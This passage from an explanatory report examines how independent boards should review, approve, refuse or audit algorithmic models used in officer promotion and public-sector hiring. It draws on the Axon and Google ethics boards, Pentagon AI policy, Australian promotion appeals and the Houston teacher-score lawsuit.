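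A model without branch data has only the combined figures. Boards selected about 68% of all officers with the phrase "decisive leader" and 55% of those without it, so the phrase appears to add 13 points. Most of that difference arises because the phrase suggests the officer is in the infantry. The IDA method would bring the estimate back down to about five points.

The board would then know that the model partly rewards officers for writing typical of the infantry. It would still have to decide whether this is a fault, because the service may have needed more infantry majors.

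#### Looking at results from later years

If a captain's score falls from 74 to 61 when the model is trained on records up to 2026 instead of 2021, reviewers can look for the phrases whose weights changed. Standards may have changed for good reasons, but a large drop confined to one branch needs an explanation.

Back-testing checks whether a model's predictions came true. Suppose a model predicts a range for the number of logisticians who will leave each quarter, and the true number should fall within it 95% of the time. Over 20 quarters, reviewers would expect about one miss. If the quarters were independent, five or more misses would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The Federal Reserve and OCC also recommended looking for clusters of misses. Five in a row after a change in pensions would suggest that the model doesn't properly account for the effect of pensions.

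Developers often set aside some old records to test the model on. The regulators considered this useful but no substitute for back-testing on a later period, because conditions change. For models that predict far into the future, they also wanted early warning measures. A board could check after one year whether officers with high scores were doing well in their first job as majors, instead of waiting ten years to see who commanded a battalion.

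Overrides are another source of evidence. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, as a sign that a model might need to be rebuilt. The Army could apply this to the officers its staff added to AutoCSL's list by hand. If those officers did as well at the assessment as the ones the algorithm selected, the algorithm was probably missing good people. This comparison would provide little evidence about officers whom the staff didn't add.

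#### Comparing the model with a second one

A second model is a good way to find files that a person should review. If one model ranks a captain in the top tenth and another ranks her in the bottom half, at least one is probably wrong. But Gelder and colleagues caution that both models may err in the same way, and the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that a close match between models' results can give a "false degree of comfort".

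Suppose two models each decide whether 2,000 files deserve a place, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about five files, and comparing their decisions will reveal the other 190 errors. If both were trained on the same biased boards' decisions, they might share 90 errors. The models would then agree on 99% of the files, and comparing them would reveal only 20 errors.

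Two models from different companies can be less informative than one model and a few experienced readers. A better second model would learn from something other than past selections, such as later performance. However, the service has that record only for the people it promoted. The board should use the comparison to find suspicious files, and should not treat agreement between the models as proof that the scores are fair.

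### Does distance cost too much knowledge?

People who work with promotions every day can catch mistakes that an outsider would make. Suppose a reviewer finds that 300 captains have no ordinary evaluation for one year and concludes that the records are unreliable. A clerk in the personnel command could explain that the captains were at school that year and schools use a different form. A board that had no contact with the command might spend weeks investigating the gap, or reject a good model because of it.

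The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted reviewers to know the business that used the model. They accepted that developers and users were sometimes the best people to do part of the testing, but an independent party then had to examine that work critically and do more of its own.

A personnel board could work the same way. The command would run the first tests and hand over its files. The reviewers would then repeat a random sample and add tests the command had not seen. If the command had run 50 tests and misreported five, repeating ten would give the reviewers about a 69% chance of finding at least one false result. Repeating 20 would raise it to about 93%.

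Reviewers could also spend a week or two with career managers and watch how they use the scores. Some would come to like the people they met, which is a real risk, but frequent contact is acceptable if the command controls neither the reviewers' careers nor their choice of tests. JPMorgan's reviewers gave way to pressure over a deadline, and nothing in the case suggests that they knew too much about the traders' work.

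Small employers have the most trouble separating the board from the model's users. In a company with 200 employees, everyone who knows the jobs may answer to the managing director who bought the software. The company could send the model to outside testers, have staff explain the jobs to them, and let employees read the results at the same time as the director.

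## Should the board be able to stop a model, and who answers for the outcome?

Independent reviewers can reach an honest conclusion, but someone still has to act on it. Suppose the seven-member board finds that the captains' promotion score misses a quarter of the good intelligence officers. The personnel command may still be able to use the score, depending on how much power the service has given the board.

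### From advice to veto

| Power | What happens if the board objects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The command reads the objections and decides | Nobody outside learns that the board objected |
| Published advice | The command can go ahead, but captains and legislators can read the objections | It works only if outsiders pay attention |
| Approval with conditions | The command may use the score within limits, such as withholding it for intelligence officers | Someone has to check that the command respects the limits |
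| Refusal with a written override | The command must stop unless a senior official overrules the board in writing | An official who wants the model may overrule every refusal |
| Veto | The command must stop | Nobody can correct a board that is wrong |

Of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues studied, three could only advise and five could refuse a model. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content, as Schuett and colleagues note, but it can't decide whether Meta may release a product. A German works council has no final veto over monitoring software because a conciliation committee can overrule it.

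A review board may also have more power than its rules suggest if it controls the timing. If nobody may use the score until the reviewers report, and they report a week after the annual promotion board meets, the model can't be used for another year.

### How blame can distort a review

Gelder and colleagues don't say which of these powers a board should have. They worry about what happens when an organisation blames people for some mistakes and not for others.

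Reviewers are safer refusing a model than approving it. If they approve one that harms officers' careers, people will ask who approved it, but hardly anyone will complain if they refuse one that would have helped, because the captains who would have benefited can't know it. Gelder and colleagues think the board may become "destructively conservative" if reviewers can also block a model on their own.

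Formal approval may make the sponsor feel that responsibility for any harm has passed to the review board. But the risks change after approval, for example when raters adopt new phrases or a promotion board starts to rely too much on the score. The sponsor is usually better placed than the reviewers to notice such changes, so Gelder and colleagues want sponsors to stay involved.

Schuett and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI companies, where other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board. Suppose a sponsor's own tests catch 70% of faults, and a board's tests catch 70% of the faults that reach it. Together they would miss 9%. If the sponsor stops testing because the board will do it, 30% of faults get through, as many as before the board existed.

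Gelder and colleagues argue from incentives and give no evidence that real boards refuse too often. JPMorgan's model reviewers, under pressure from the traders, approved too readily. A promotion model's reviewers could face similar pressure, because they will hear from the personnel command about the deadline but not from the captains who were overlooked.

### What a refusal costs

Suppose the promotion board overlooks 60 deserving captains a year when it reads the files without a model's score. A sound model would reduce the number to 40, but a faulty one would raise it to 90. After testing, the reviewers think there is an 80% chance the model is sound.

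| Decision | Model | Captains overlooked | Blame if only harmful approvals count | Cost if wrong refusals count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Sound | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve | Faulty | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Refuse | Sound | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Refuse | Faulty | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewers who answer only for harmful approvals face an expected blame of 6 if they approve the model (a 20% chance of 30) and none if they refuse it. Refusing would be better for them even if they were 99% sure that the model was sound. But approval would lead to 50 overlooked captains a year on average, compared with 60 after a refusal, so refusing would leave ten more captains overlooked each year.

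If the board must also record the cost of a wrong refusal, the expected cost is 6 for approval and 16 for refusal. The reviewers would now approve the model, and would refuse it only if the chance of a fault exceeded 40%.

The comparison with the human process is essential because even the sound model overlooks 40 captains, and critics could blame the reviewers for every one. Gelder and colleagues want organisations to judge a model against the existing process, including that process's shortcomings.

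In practice, nobody knows how many captains the human board overlooks. The service could estimate the number by asking a second panel to judge the same files, though both panels may overlook the same captains. The review board should make the estimate itself, because the model's sponsor gains from making the old process look bad.

The total number of mistakes can also be misleading. If a sound model overlooked 40 captains, all of them in military intelligence, reviewers might reasonably prefer 60 mistakes spread across the service. They should be free to reject the model on those grounds, as long as they say so and state how many more captains will be overlooked as a result.

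### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

A board with too little power can also fail. Google announced an outside council on AI on March 26, 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed eight members who would meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions, but Walker, the company's president of global affairs, did not mention any power to make decisions.

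Within a week, one person had declined the invitation and Google staff were petitioning against another, according to Time's *Google AI ethics council scrapped*. Google ended the council on April 4. Because the council collapsed over its membership, it is weak evidence about whether advice works, but it does show how easily a company can dissolve a board that exists only by its own choice.

The ethics board at Axon, the company that makes Tasers, had some influence before members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), those members credit their advice with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media.

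In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser. Police would have used it only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The members knew Axon could ignore them, so they also set out the controls they would want if the trial went ahead.

On June 2, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and surround them with surveillance cameras. The board had never evaluated that use, according to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*, which the former members wrote. Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6.

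Axon paused the project the same day. The resignations and the public reaction seem to have prompted the pause, since the vote had not stopped the project. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said he had meant the announcement to start a conversation, according to the Associated Press's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022).

Both companies' boards dealt with products that affect the public, and armed drones in schools were bound to make the news, but a faulty promotion score probably wouldn't. A captain who resigned from a review board in protest would attract little attention and might damage her career, so a personnel board can't count on resignation as its last resort.

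Axon's change of plan is more directly relevant because the board considered one use and the company announced another. Managers might similarly take a forecast approved for training budgets and use it to plan layoffs. A board's power to refuse is useful only if it covers new uses of existing models as well as new models.

The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that the board's reports no longer seemed to be on Axon's website. A personnel board should therefore deposit its reports with an office that the sponsor doesn't control.

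### The Pentagon's orders to move faster

US defence leaders currently think delay is the greater danger. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued a strategy to speed up its use of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute and pass other obstacles up for immediate resolution. The barriers Hegseth wants to remove include some in testing, certification and security approval.

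He reasons that military AI is a race, and that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfect systems. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks". Gelder and colleagues raise the same concern about lost benefits, which here means that soldiers go without a useful system while it is under review.

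Even critics such as Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. One security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and in that time a service would retrain an annual promotion model at least once.

But they argue that waiving a review doesn't give the Pentagon the staff or equipment to find out whether a system works. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum made the assurance of AI systems one of its four aims but didn't name an office to carry it out. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but by August the department had missed its deadlines for all three.

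Kane and Chaudhry write mainly about generative AI and the selection of targets in war. A promotion score that changes once a year should be easier to test than those systems. There is also less reason to hurry, because an adversary gains little if the Army takes three more weeks to select officers for promotion to major.

The strategy doesn't mention promotion models, but it applies to the whole department. Military Times describes the Air Force's experiments with promotion boards at a time when all the services are under orders to use more AI. None of these accounts mentions a waiver for a personnel model.

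The Barrier Removal Board can't waive the main rules for officer promotion boards, because Congress wrote them into law. It can presumably waive the department's own instruction on verification, validation and accreditation, except where a statute requires the same thing. If only a department instruction required a review board, that requirement would be just as open to waiver, which is a strong reason for Congress to create the board by law.

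In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress required an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior Pentagon officials will formulate policy on evaluating AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The committee could set standards for promotion models, but its members will work for the same leaders who want to adopt AI faster.

Civilian agencies must publish and justify their AI waivers, but Hegseth's memorandum does not require this of the Barrier Removal Board. It does order the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to rank AI projects by speed and impact. If the department judged reviewers by speed alone, it would reverse the earlier problem. It would hold them responsible for every delay but not for overlooked captains, so they would approve a model even if it was probably faulty.

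Some of Hegseth's methods would suit a review board. Each of his priority projects has a single accountable leader. Any office that denies the Chief Digital and AI Office's request for data must justify the denial within seven days. The under secretary can then overturn the denial or refer it to the deputy secretary. A review board waiting for personnel records could use the same rule.

The policy may change again. On October 27, 2026, the under secretary, Emil Michael, ordered a study of commercial AI on classified networks, with recommendations for managing AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. His office is also responsible for the Barrier Removal Board.

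### A refusal that a named official can overrule

For a promotion score, the best of the five powers is probably a refusal that a senior civilian can override in writing. Advice alone is too easy to ignore. A veto would give the board's seven members the final decision on how many captains the service may overlook to save time, and the secretary, who answers to Congress for promotions, could not correct them. Published advice should be enough for a forecast of training places.

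The official who can override the board should rank above the personnel command, such as an assistant secretary, and should sign a statement of why the service is going ahead despite the board's objections. The override should cover one version of the model and one use, and it could not make an unlawful use lawful. The reviewers should list the controls they would want if they were overruled, as Axon's board did.

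Having to sign an override may not deter an official who will have changed jobs before the results are known. The board should therefore send the results, with the original override attached, to whoever then holds the post and to the inspector general.

Overrides would also help show whether the board is too cautious. When a refusal stands, nobody learns how the model would have performed. If an official overrules ten refusals and eight of the models work better than the old process, the board should probably relax its standards.

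### Deadlines and written reasons

A deadline stops a board from blocking a model by doing nothing, but either default creates a problem when time runs out. If the model passes automatically, the sponsor can get it approved by withholding data until the last week. If it fails automatically, the board can refuse it without giving a reason.

One solution is to give the board eight weeks to decide, starting when it has the code, the data and a place to run them, and not counting time spent waiting for the sponsor to provide something. If the board still hasn't decided by then, the case would go to the official who can override refusals. That official would see the tests completed so far and could allow a limited trial or wait for the remaining tests.

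Written reasons make a board's excessive caution easier to spot. A refusal should state the fault, the evidence for it, the estimated loss from continuing without the model, and the change that would lead to approval. That change should be specific, such as "the error rate for intelligence officers must fall from 25% to below 5%" rather than "more testing is needed." Approvals need written reasons too, since a board under pressure to move quickly may otherwise approve a model without explaining why it ignored a bad result.

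### Staged roll-out and a rule for stopping

Gelder and colleagues recommend introducing a new process in steps, because some risks will appear only in use and a small start limits the harm. The review board could make this a condition of approval. In the first year, the service would calculate the captains' scores but not show them to the promotion board. In the second, the promotion board would see scores for one competitive category, such as logistics. Captains compete only within their own category, so the promotion board would judge all rivals by the same method. Other categories would follow in the third year.

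The board should write down in advance which result would stop the roll-out. Suppose that 3% of the captains whom the old process ranked low deserved promotion. Each year, a panel that can't see the scores reads a random 200 of the files that the model ranked low. If the model is as accurate as the old process, the panel should find about six deserving captains. The board could stop the roll-out if the panel finds 12 or more. A model with the same 3% error rate would reach 12 about 2% of the time, while one with an 8% error rate would do so about 88% of the time.

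Without a written limit, a sponsor who had spent two years on the roll-out could easily find an excuse for 13.

The service must also be able to return to its old process. Gelder and colleagues, in a fictional case about selecting Marines for special operations, warn that an organisation may not be able to simply restore an expensive old process after a model fails. The captains' score saves promotion board members weeks of work, and the service should keep those weeks free in their calendars until the roll-out is complete. Otherwise, if the review board stopped the model, nobody would have time to read the files.

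### Approvals that expire

An approval with an end date makes it harder for a sponsor to treat the matter as closed. It could last until the model is next retrained, with a full review at least every three years. To renew it, the sponsor would have to report the errors in each branch, the corrections staff made by hand and any new uses of the score. If the sponsor did nothing, the approval would lapse.

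Kane and Chaudhry suggest a way to do this without long delays. They would make provisional security approval the normal procedure for AI that changes quickly, but keep a separate test of whether the AI works, and let nobody relax that test. A service could similarly let a new promotion model onto its network within weeks but withhold its scores from the promotion board until reviewers had tested them.

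### Who answers for what

Each party should answer for what it controls. The developer answers for the accuracy of the documentation, and the review board answers for its tests and reasons. The sponsor answers for the results of using the model, even after approval, and for telling the review board when something changes. An official who overrules the review board answers for that decision. The promotion board remains responsible for its recommendation on each captain, and its members can't excuse a poor choice by pointing to the model's score.

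Reviewers also need some protection from blame, or they will go back to refusing everything. If they ran the agreed tests, reported the results honestly and still missed a fault, the service should improve the tests and not blame the reviewers. But they should have to explain their decision if they skipped the error rates by branch because the command was in a hurry.

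## Can appeals after the decision replace review before it?

Even an honest review board can miss a fault, so the people a model scores need a way to challenge the result. Appeals take little work until somebody complains, and they deal with actual decisions about particular people. But they can't replace the board, because an appeal begins only when someone suspects a mistake, and the people a model harms often have no reason to suspect one.

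### Eleven overturned promotions in Australia

In Australia's federal public service, an independent official, the Merit Protection Commissioner, reviews promotions when an employee thinks a less able colleague got the job. In 2021–22 these reviews exposed a problem with automated selection at Services Australia, an agency with more than 34,000 staff. The main account is in the Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022).

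In December 2020 the agency advertised jobs at two grades and received about 18,000 applications. It had hired a recruitment company to run the selection online, partly with AI. Applicants took psychometric tests, filled in questionnaires and recorded video answers to set questions. They had to reach a benchmark at each step to continue. Their rating on the last step determined whether they entered a pool of people the agency could promote. No panel screened the applications or interviewed anyone.

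Services Australia began promoting people from the pools in August 2021 and promoted 747 employees in all. The Commissioner received 279 applications for review. Sixteen committees examined 115 of the promotions and overturned 11, or 9.6%. In all other recruitment that year, committees overturned one promotion out of 154, or about 0.6%.

Each committee had three independent members, and nobody could tell them what to decide. They read the applications, referees' reports and selection records, and could interview the candidates. They could overturn a promotion only if someone else in the review had more merit than the person promoted. They could not overturn one because the selection process was badly designed. The agency had to accept their decision.

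The 11 reversals are good evidence that something went wrong, but they don't show what. Some committees might have preferred a different person because employees gave them evidence the software didn't have, but this is unlikely to explain a rate about 15 times as high as in other agencies, where employees could also submit new evidence. The Commissioner's report doesn't separate the AI from the ordinary tests, so the fault may have been in the benchmarks, which removed anyone who did badly at a single step.

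### The people who didn't complain

The committees examined only 15% of the promotions. If the other 632 had the same error rate, about 60 more were wrong. The real number could be much lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to complain. It could also be higher, because the committees compared each person promoted only with colleagues who had joined the review, and so ignored any better candidate who had not.

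Many people, including all applicants from outside the public service, could not ask for a review. Only permanent public servants in a lower grade who had sought a job in the same location as the successful applicant could do so, and they had 14 days to act.

Across the whole public service that year, 617 of the 733 eligible applications, or 84%, came from people who had won promotions in the same recruitment round. They applied as a precaution, so that they could claim a colleague's job if a committee took away theirs. The other 116 came from people the agencies had turned down. An employer who used the number of appeals to judge how many people felt wronged by a model could therefore be badly misled.

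The surge of applications also created a backlog. Two employees in the Commissioner's office handled promotion reviews, mostly by hand. Services Australia paid for two more positions for six months, extra hours for the committee chairs, and a consultant to start automating the paperwork. The committees overturned far more of the agency's promotions than usual, so the money doesn't seem to have made them lenient. Still, a body that hears complaints about a model should not need funding from the agency that used it. A service that adopts a promotion model should set aside money for appeals beforehand, because one fault can produce hundreds of complaints at once.

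Under the remedy, eleven employees also lost promotions that the agency had already announced, although nothing suggests they had done anything wrong. Services Australia then reviewed its methods and identified changes for future rounds, but the Commissioner's report mentions no review of the 632 promotions that the committees had not examined.

### What Australia changed afterwards

The Merit Protection Commissioner responded to the appeals by recommending more checks before and during use, in *Guidance material for using AI-assisted and automated technologies in public sector recruitment* (2022), published that November. Graduate trainees who researched the guidance found that 15 of 66 agencies had used such tools in the previous year. Most of the agencies that had stopped using them said the tools had not worked as intended.

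The advice was that agencies should ask a supplier for long-term evidence that its tool measures what the supplier claims, and find out whether anyone has tested it on Australians with disabilities and First Nations people. They should also consider running a new tool alongside the old method and having a third party evaluate it, and avoid rejecting people on the result of one automated test, which Services Australia's benchmarks could do. This advice was sensible, but it was only guidance, and an agency that hired a third party would choose and pay its own reviewer.

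A larger reform applies to jobs advertised since April 1, 2025. Reviewers now assess whether the whole selection process was based on merit. Previously, the Australian Public Service Commission explains, they judged only whether the person promoted was better than the person complaining. Regulations on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024) also replaced review by a committee with review by the Commissioner, who appoints one or more reviewers from outside the agency.

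An application now freezes the disputed promotion and any others from the same process that have not yet taken effect. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Guidance on review of promotion decisions in the Australian Public Service* (2024), if a fault in the process could have changed the result, the Commissioner normally overturns the promotion and recommends that the agency stop using the pool. One application can therefore lead an agency to stop relying on a faulty process, whereas the old committees could only replace one person with another.

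The Commissioner can also start a review without a complaint, as early as the day an agency advertises a job. This comes close to the work of a review board, but such a review can't overturn a decision already made, and it covers only the lower and middle grades. Reviewers may consider only information that the agency had at the time, so they apparently couldn't use a later study finding that the software marked down people with strong accents.

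There is little evidence yet of how the new powers work. In May 2026 the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Find out if a promotion decision and selection exercise has been reviewed* listed two finished reviews, both of which let the promotion proceed, and one unfinished review that the Commissioner had started without an application. No entry mentions automated assessment. Reviews under the old rules will continue until the end of 2026, according to the Commissioner's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025).

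Australia lets an independent selection process replace the right to appeal in one situation. An agency can pay the Commissioner to set up an independent committee that runs the whole selection, and nobody can then seek a review of the resulting promotions. That is reasonable when three people have read every file. It would be riskier if reviewers had checked a model instead, because a fault they missed could affect thousands of people who could not appeal.

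By 2026 Australia had added review before use to its system of appeals. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Principles for agency use of AI in Recruitment* (2026) require an agency to assess the impact of a new AI tool before using it and to refer high-risk uses to an AI Review Committee. Agencies must also tell candidates how and when they will use AI. When AI helps with shortlisting, the principles suggest that the selection panel check a random sample of applications.

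### Checking decisions without waiting for a complaint

Random checks can find errors that nobody has complained about, and they give a fairer estimate of how common errors are. The Canadian province of British Columbia had an independent merit commissioner who audited hiring this way. *BC Quietly Kills an Office That Ensured Merit-Based Hiring* (MacLeod, 2026) reports that the office audited a random sample of 272 of one year's 11,467 appointments and found that merit had not determined the result in 10% of them. Given the sample size, the true figure was probably between about 6% and 14%.

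These audits did not involve AI, but the method would suit a promotion model well. Auditing 272 files is much less work than reading 11,467, and an audit includes people who never suspected a mistake. It still happens after the decision, so it can correct next year's model more easily than this year's promotions.

The audits also depended on the government's goodwill. In February 2026 it announced that it would close the office and move the work to the public service staffing agency. The finance minister argued that the agency had absorbed the principle of merit, while the main public employees' union called the change a conflict of interest. The minister's argument is hard to accept because the latest published audit found that the share of appointments not based on merit had risen from 6% to 10%.

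### Houston's teachers and their secret scores

Teachers in Houston had a much stronger right to a hearing than most employees, but they could not use it to check their computer-calculated scores. Between 2011 and 2015, the school district rated many of them with value-added scores, the kind of measure that Washington's schools also used. The software company SAS calculated the scores. A teacher's rating depended on the score divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, and a result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories.

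The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how much depended on these scores. Pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal for most of that period. From 2012 the district could refuse to renew a teacher's contract for low value-added results. It aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. In each of three school years, between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left.

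Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal could bring a representative, question witnesses, give evidence to a hearing examiner and address the school board. But SAS kept its code and methods secret even from the district. The district never checked the scores or paid anyone else to. The teachers' own expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than any teacher.

Finding a mistake would not have helped a teacher much either. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change their colleagues' scores. So the accuracy of each score depended on data about other teachers' pupils, which no individual teacher could see.

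#### What the court decided

The union and a group of teachers sued in 2014. On May 4, 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith allowed them to continue with their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over a drug test and could not get a second test because someone had destroyed their urine samples. The teachers similarly had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

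The judge ruled before trial, so the teachers had not yet won. He also did not order SAS to reveal its code. He thought if a public employer makes important decisions with a secret algorithm nobody can check, the right remedy is to end the policy while keeping the company's secrets protected.

The teachers lost their three other claims, which were that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, that the system was too vague for teachers to know how to improve their ratings, and that the district treated them unequally by pressing supervisors to match classroom ratings to the scores. On the first claim, the judge accepted that the Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools. One of the teachers' experts had also conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

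The result shows that a court may be willing to judge very little of a model. The claim that survived was about whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly. The court applied only a very lenient test to the question of whether the scores measured teaching well enough to justify dismissing someone. A school district could therefore publish its code, calculate every score correctly and keep using a poor model. A review board can demand more than the rational connection that the court's test required.

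#### How the case ended

Education Week (2017) reported that the two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel of staff and district representatives to recommend changes to appraisals. The union's local president said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

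The settlement came roughly six years after the scores were introduced, and the district had dropped its contract with SAS in 2016. The settlement was too late for many of the people affected. The union identified 12 members who it said had lost permanent contracts because of low scores between 2012 and 2014. All 12 had resigned, retired or moved to other jobs without dismissal proceedings, so no hearing examiner considered their scores. A review board with access to the code and data could have tested the scores before anyone's job depended on them.

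### Would an officer know enough to appeal?

A US military officer whom a promotion board passes over may be able to get a second hearing from a special selection board. Section 628 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code provides two main routes. The service secretary must convene a special board if an administrative error kept the officer from being considered at all. The secretary may convene one if the promotion board considered the officer unfairly because its decision broke the law, involved a significant error of fact or administration, or was made without important information.

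The special board reviews the officer's record as the first board should have seen it, and compares it with a sample of files from officers the first board selected and officers it rejected. If the officer succeeds, her promotion can take effect from the date it originally would have, with back pay. The remedy is generous, and an officer can use it for a missing evaluation or a medal in the wrong file because she can find such mistakes by inspecting her own record.

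A model's mistake is much harder to find. Suppose a captain's score is 61 but should have been 74, because her raters use unusual phrases. Her record is complete and correct. She knows the board did not select her, but most captains with good records have been disappointed at some point, and the board's discussions are secret. Unless the service tells her the score, she has no reason to suspect a mistake. Even if she learns the score, the secretary could reply that the software worked as designed and that a low score is a judgment, not an error of fact.

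An officer whom software removed before the board met would have a stronger case, because the law gives officers a right to be considered and allows screening only through a separate board, with notice. But she would have to find out that no person had read her file. The officers AutoCSL missed could not have used this remedy, because an invitation to command assessment is not a promotion.

A special board could also repeat the mistake. If the captain's score is part of the file and nobody corrects it, the new members will see the same 61 the old ones saw. Correcting it would require establishing what the score should have been, which would be as difficult for the captain as it was for Houston's teachers.

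A review board can deal with much of this in advance by approving a model only if captains will be able to appeal. The service would have to tell each captain that a model had scored her, show her the score and the records the model used, and be able to recalculate the score. Captains might learn which phrases raise scores and tell their raters. The service could reduce that risk by releasing scores after the promotion board has finished and changing the model before the next board meets.

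### A person's check before the decision takes effect

Requiring a person to review each decision is a compromise between approving a model and hearing appeals. California passed a law in September 2026 against dismissal by AI alone. Such a review happens before the worker loses the job and doesn't require a complaint.

The value of a review depends on who does it and what that person can see. A principal in Houston who reviewed a proposed dismissal would have had the same unexplained score as the teacher, and a reason to go along with it, because the district judged principals on how many low scorers left. A useful reviewer needs evidence other than the score and a boss who doesn't reward agreeing with it.

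US federal hiring now relies heavily on human review and later remedies. Under the Office of Personnel Management's guidance, an agency can usually avoid the federal safeguards for high-impact AI if its officials independently review each applicant's evidence, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. Agencies must still keep hiring records that an auditor can check and preserve existing ways to contest a finding of ineligibility, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*.

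Those safeguards would help an applicant whom the software wrongly recorded as lacking a degree, because she knows she has one. They would do less for an eligible applicant whom it ranked 90th when she should have been 10th, because she would probably assume that the 89 people above her were better.

### What a review board can learn from appeals

Appeals find problems that prior review tends to miss. Reviewers work mostly with old files and test for faults they have thought of, while a person who appeals brings a current case and knows her own career in detail. The committees in Australia also compared the actual candidates for a job, which is a better test of a selection process than a supplier's claims about its accuracy.

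The people who hear appeals should send every finding to the review board, with the version of the model, the officer's branch and the cause of the error, so the board can look for other officers with the same problem. Suppose a captain shows that the software ignored an evaluation written on an allied country's form. The appeal panel corrects her score. The review board finds 85 captains with the same form in their records and reruns the model for all of them. If she and 11 others would have scored high enough for a different result, the service should tell those 11 and give them a new deadline to appeal.

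The board should also count successful appeals for each branch. In the earlier example, a model screens 2,000 files and wrongly excludes 30 of one branch's 120 officers. Suppose only three of those 30 appeal, and each goes to a separate panel that sees one unlucky officer and corrects one decision. If the other 1,880 officers have won only two appeals in total, the rate of successful appeals is more than 20 times as high in the affected branch. Three cases are too few to prove a fault in the model, but they are a good reason to have people read the branch's other rejected files.

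Some unsuccessful appeals are just as informative. Under Australia's new rules, the Commissioner can find that a process was faulty but that the same person would have been promoted anyway. The promotion stands, and the agency may receive advice on the fault. A review board should hear about these cases too, because the same fault could change a later result.

A year without appeals is weak evidence that a model works, so the board would still need random checks. Its members should not hear appeals, because they would be judging a model they had approved. The appeal panel should judge each captain's file before seeing the score, then ask the board to explain any large difference between the two assessments. If the board finds a fault that affects a whole branch, it should suspend the score for that branch until the developer has fixed the fault.
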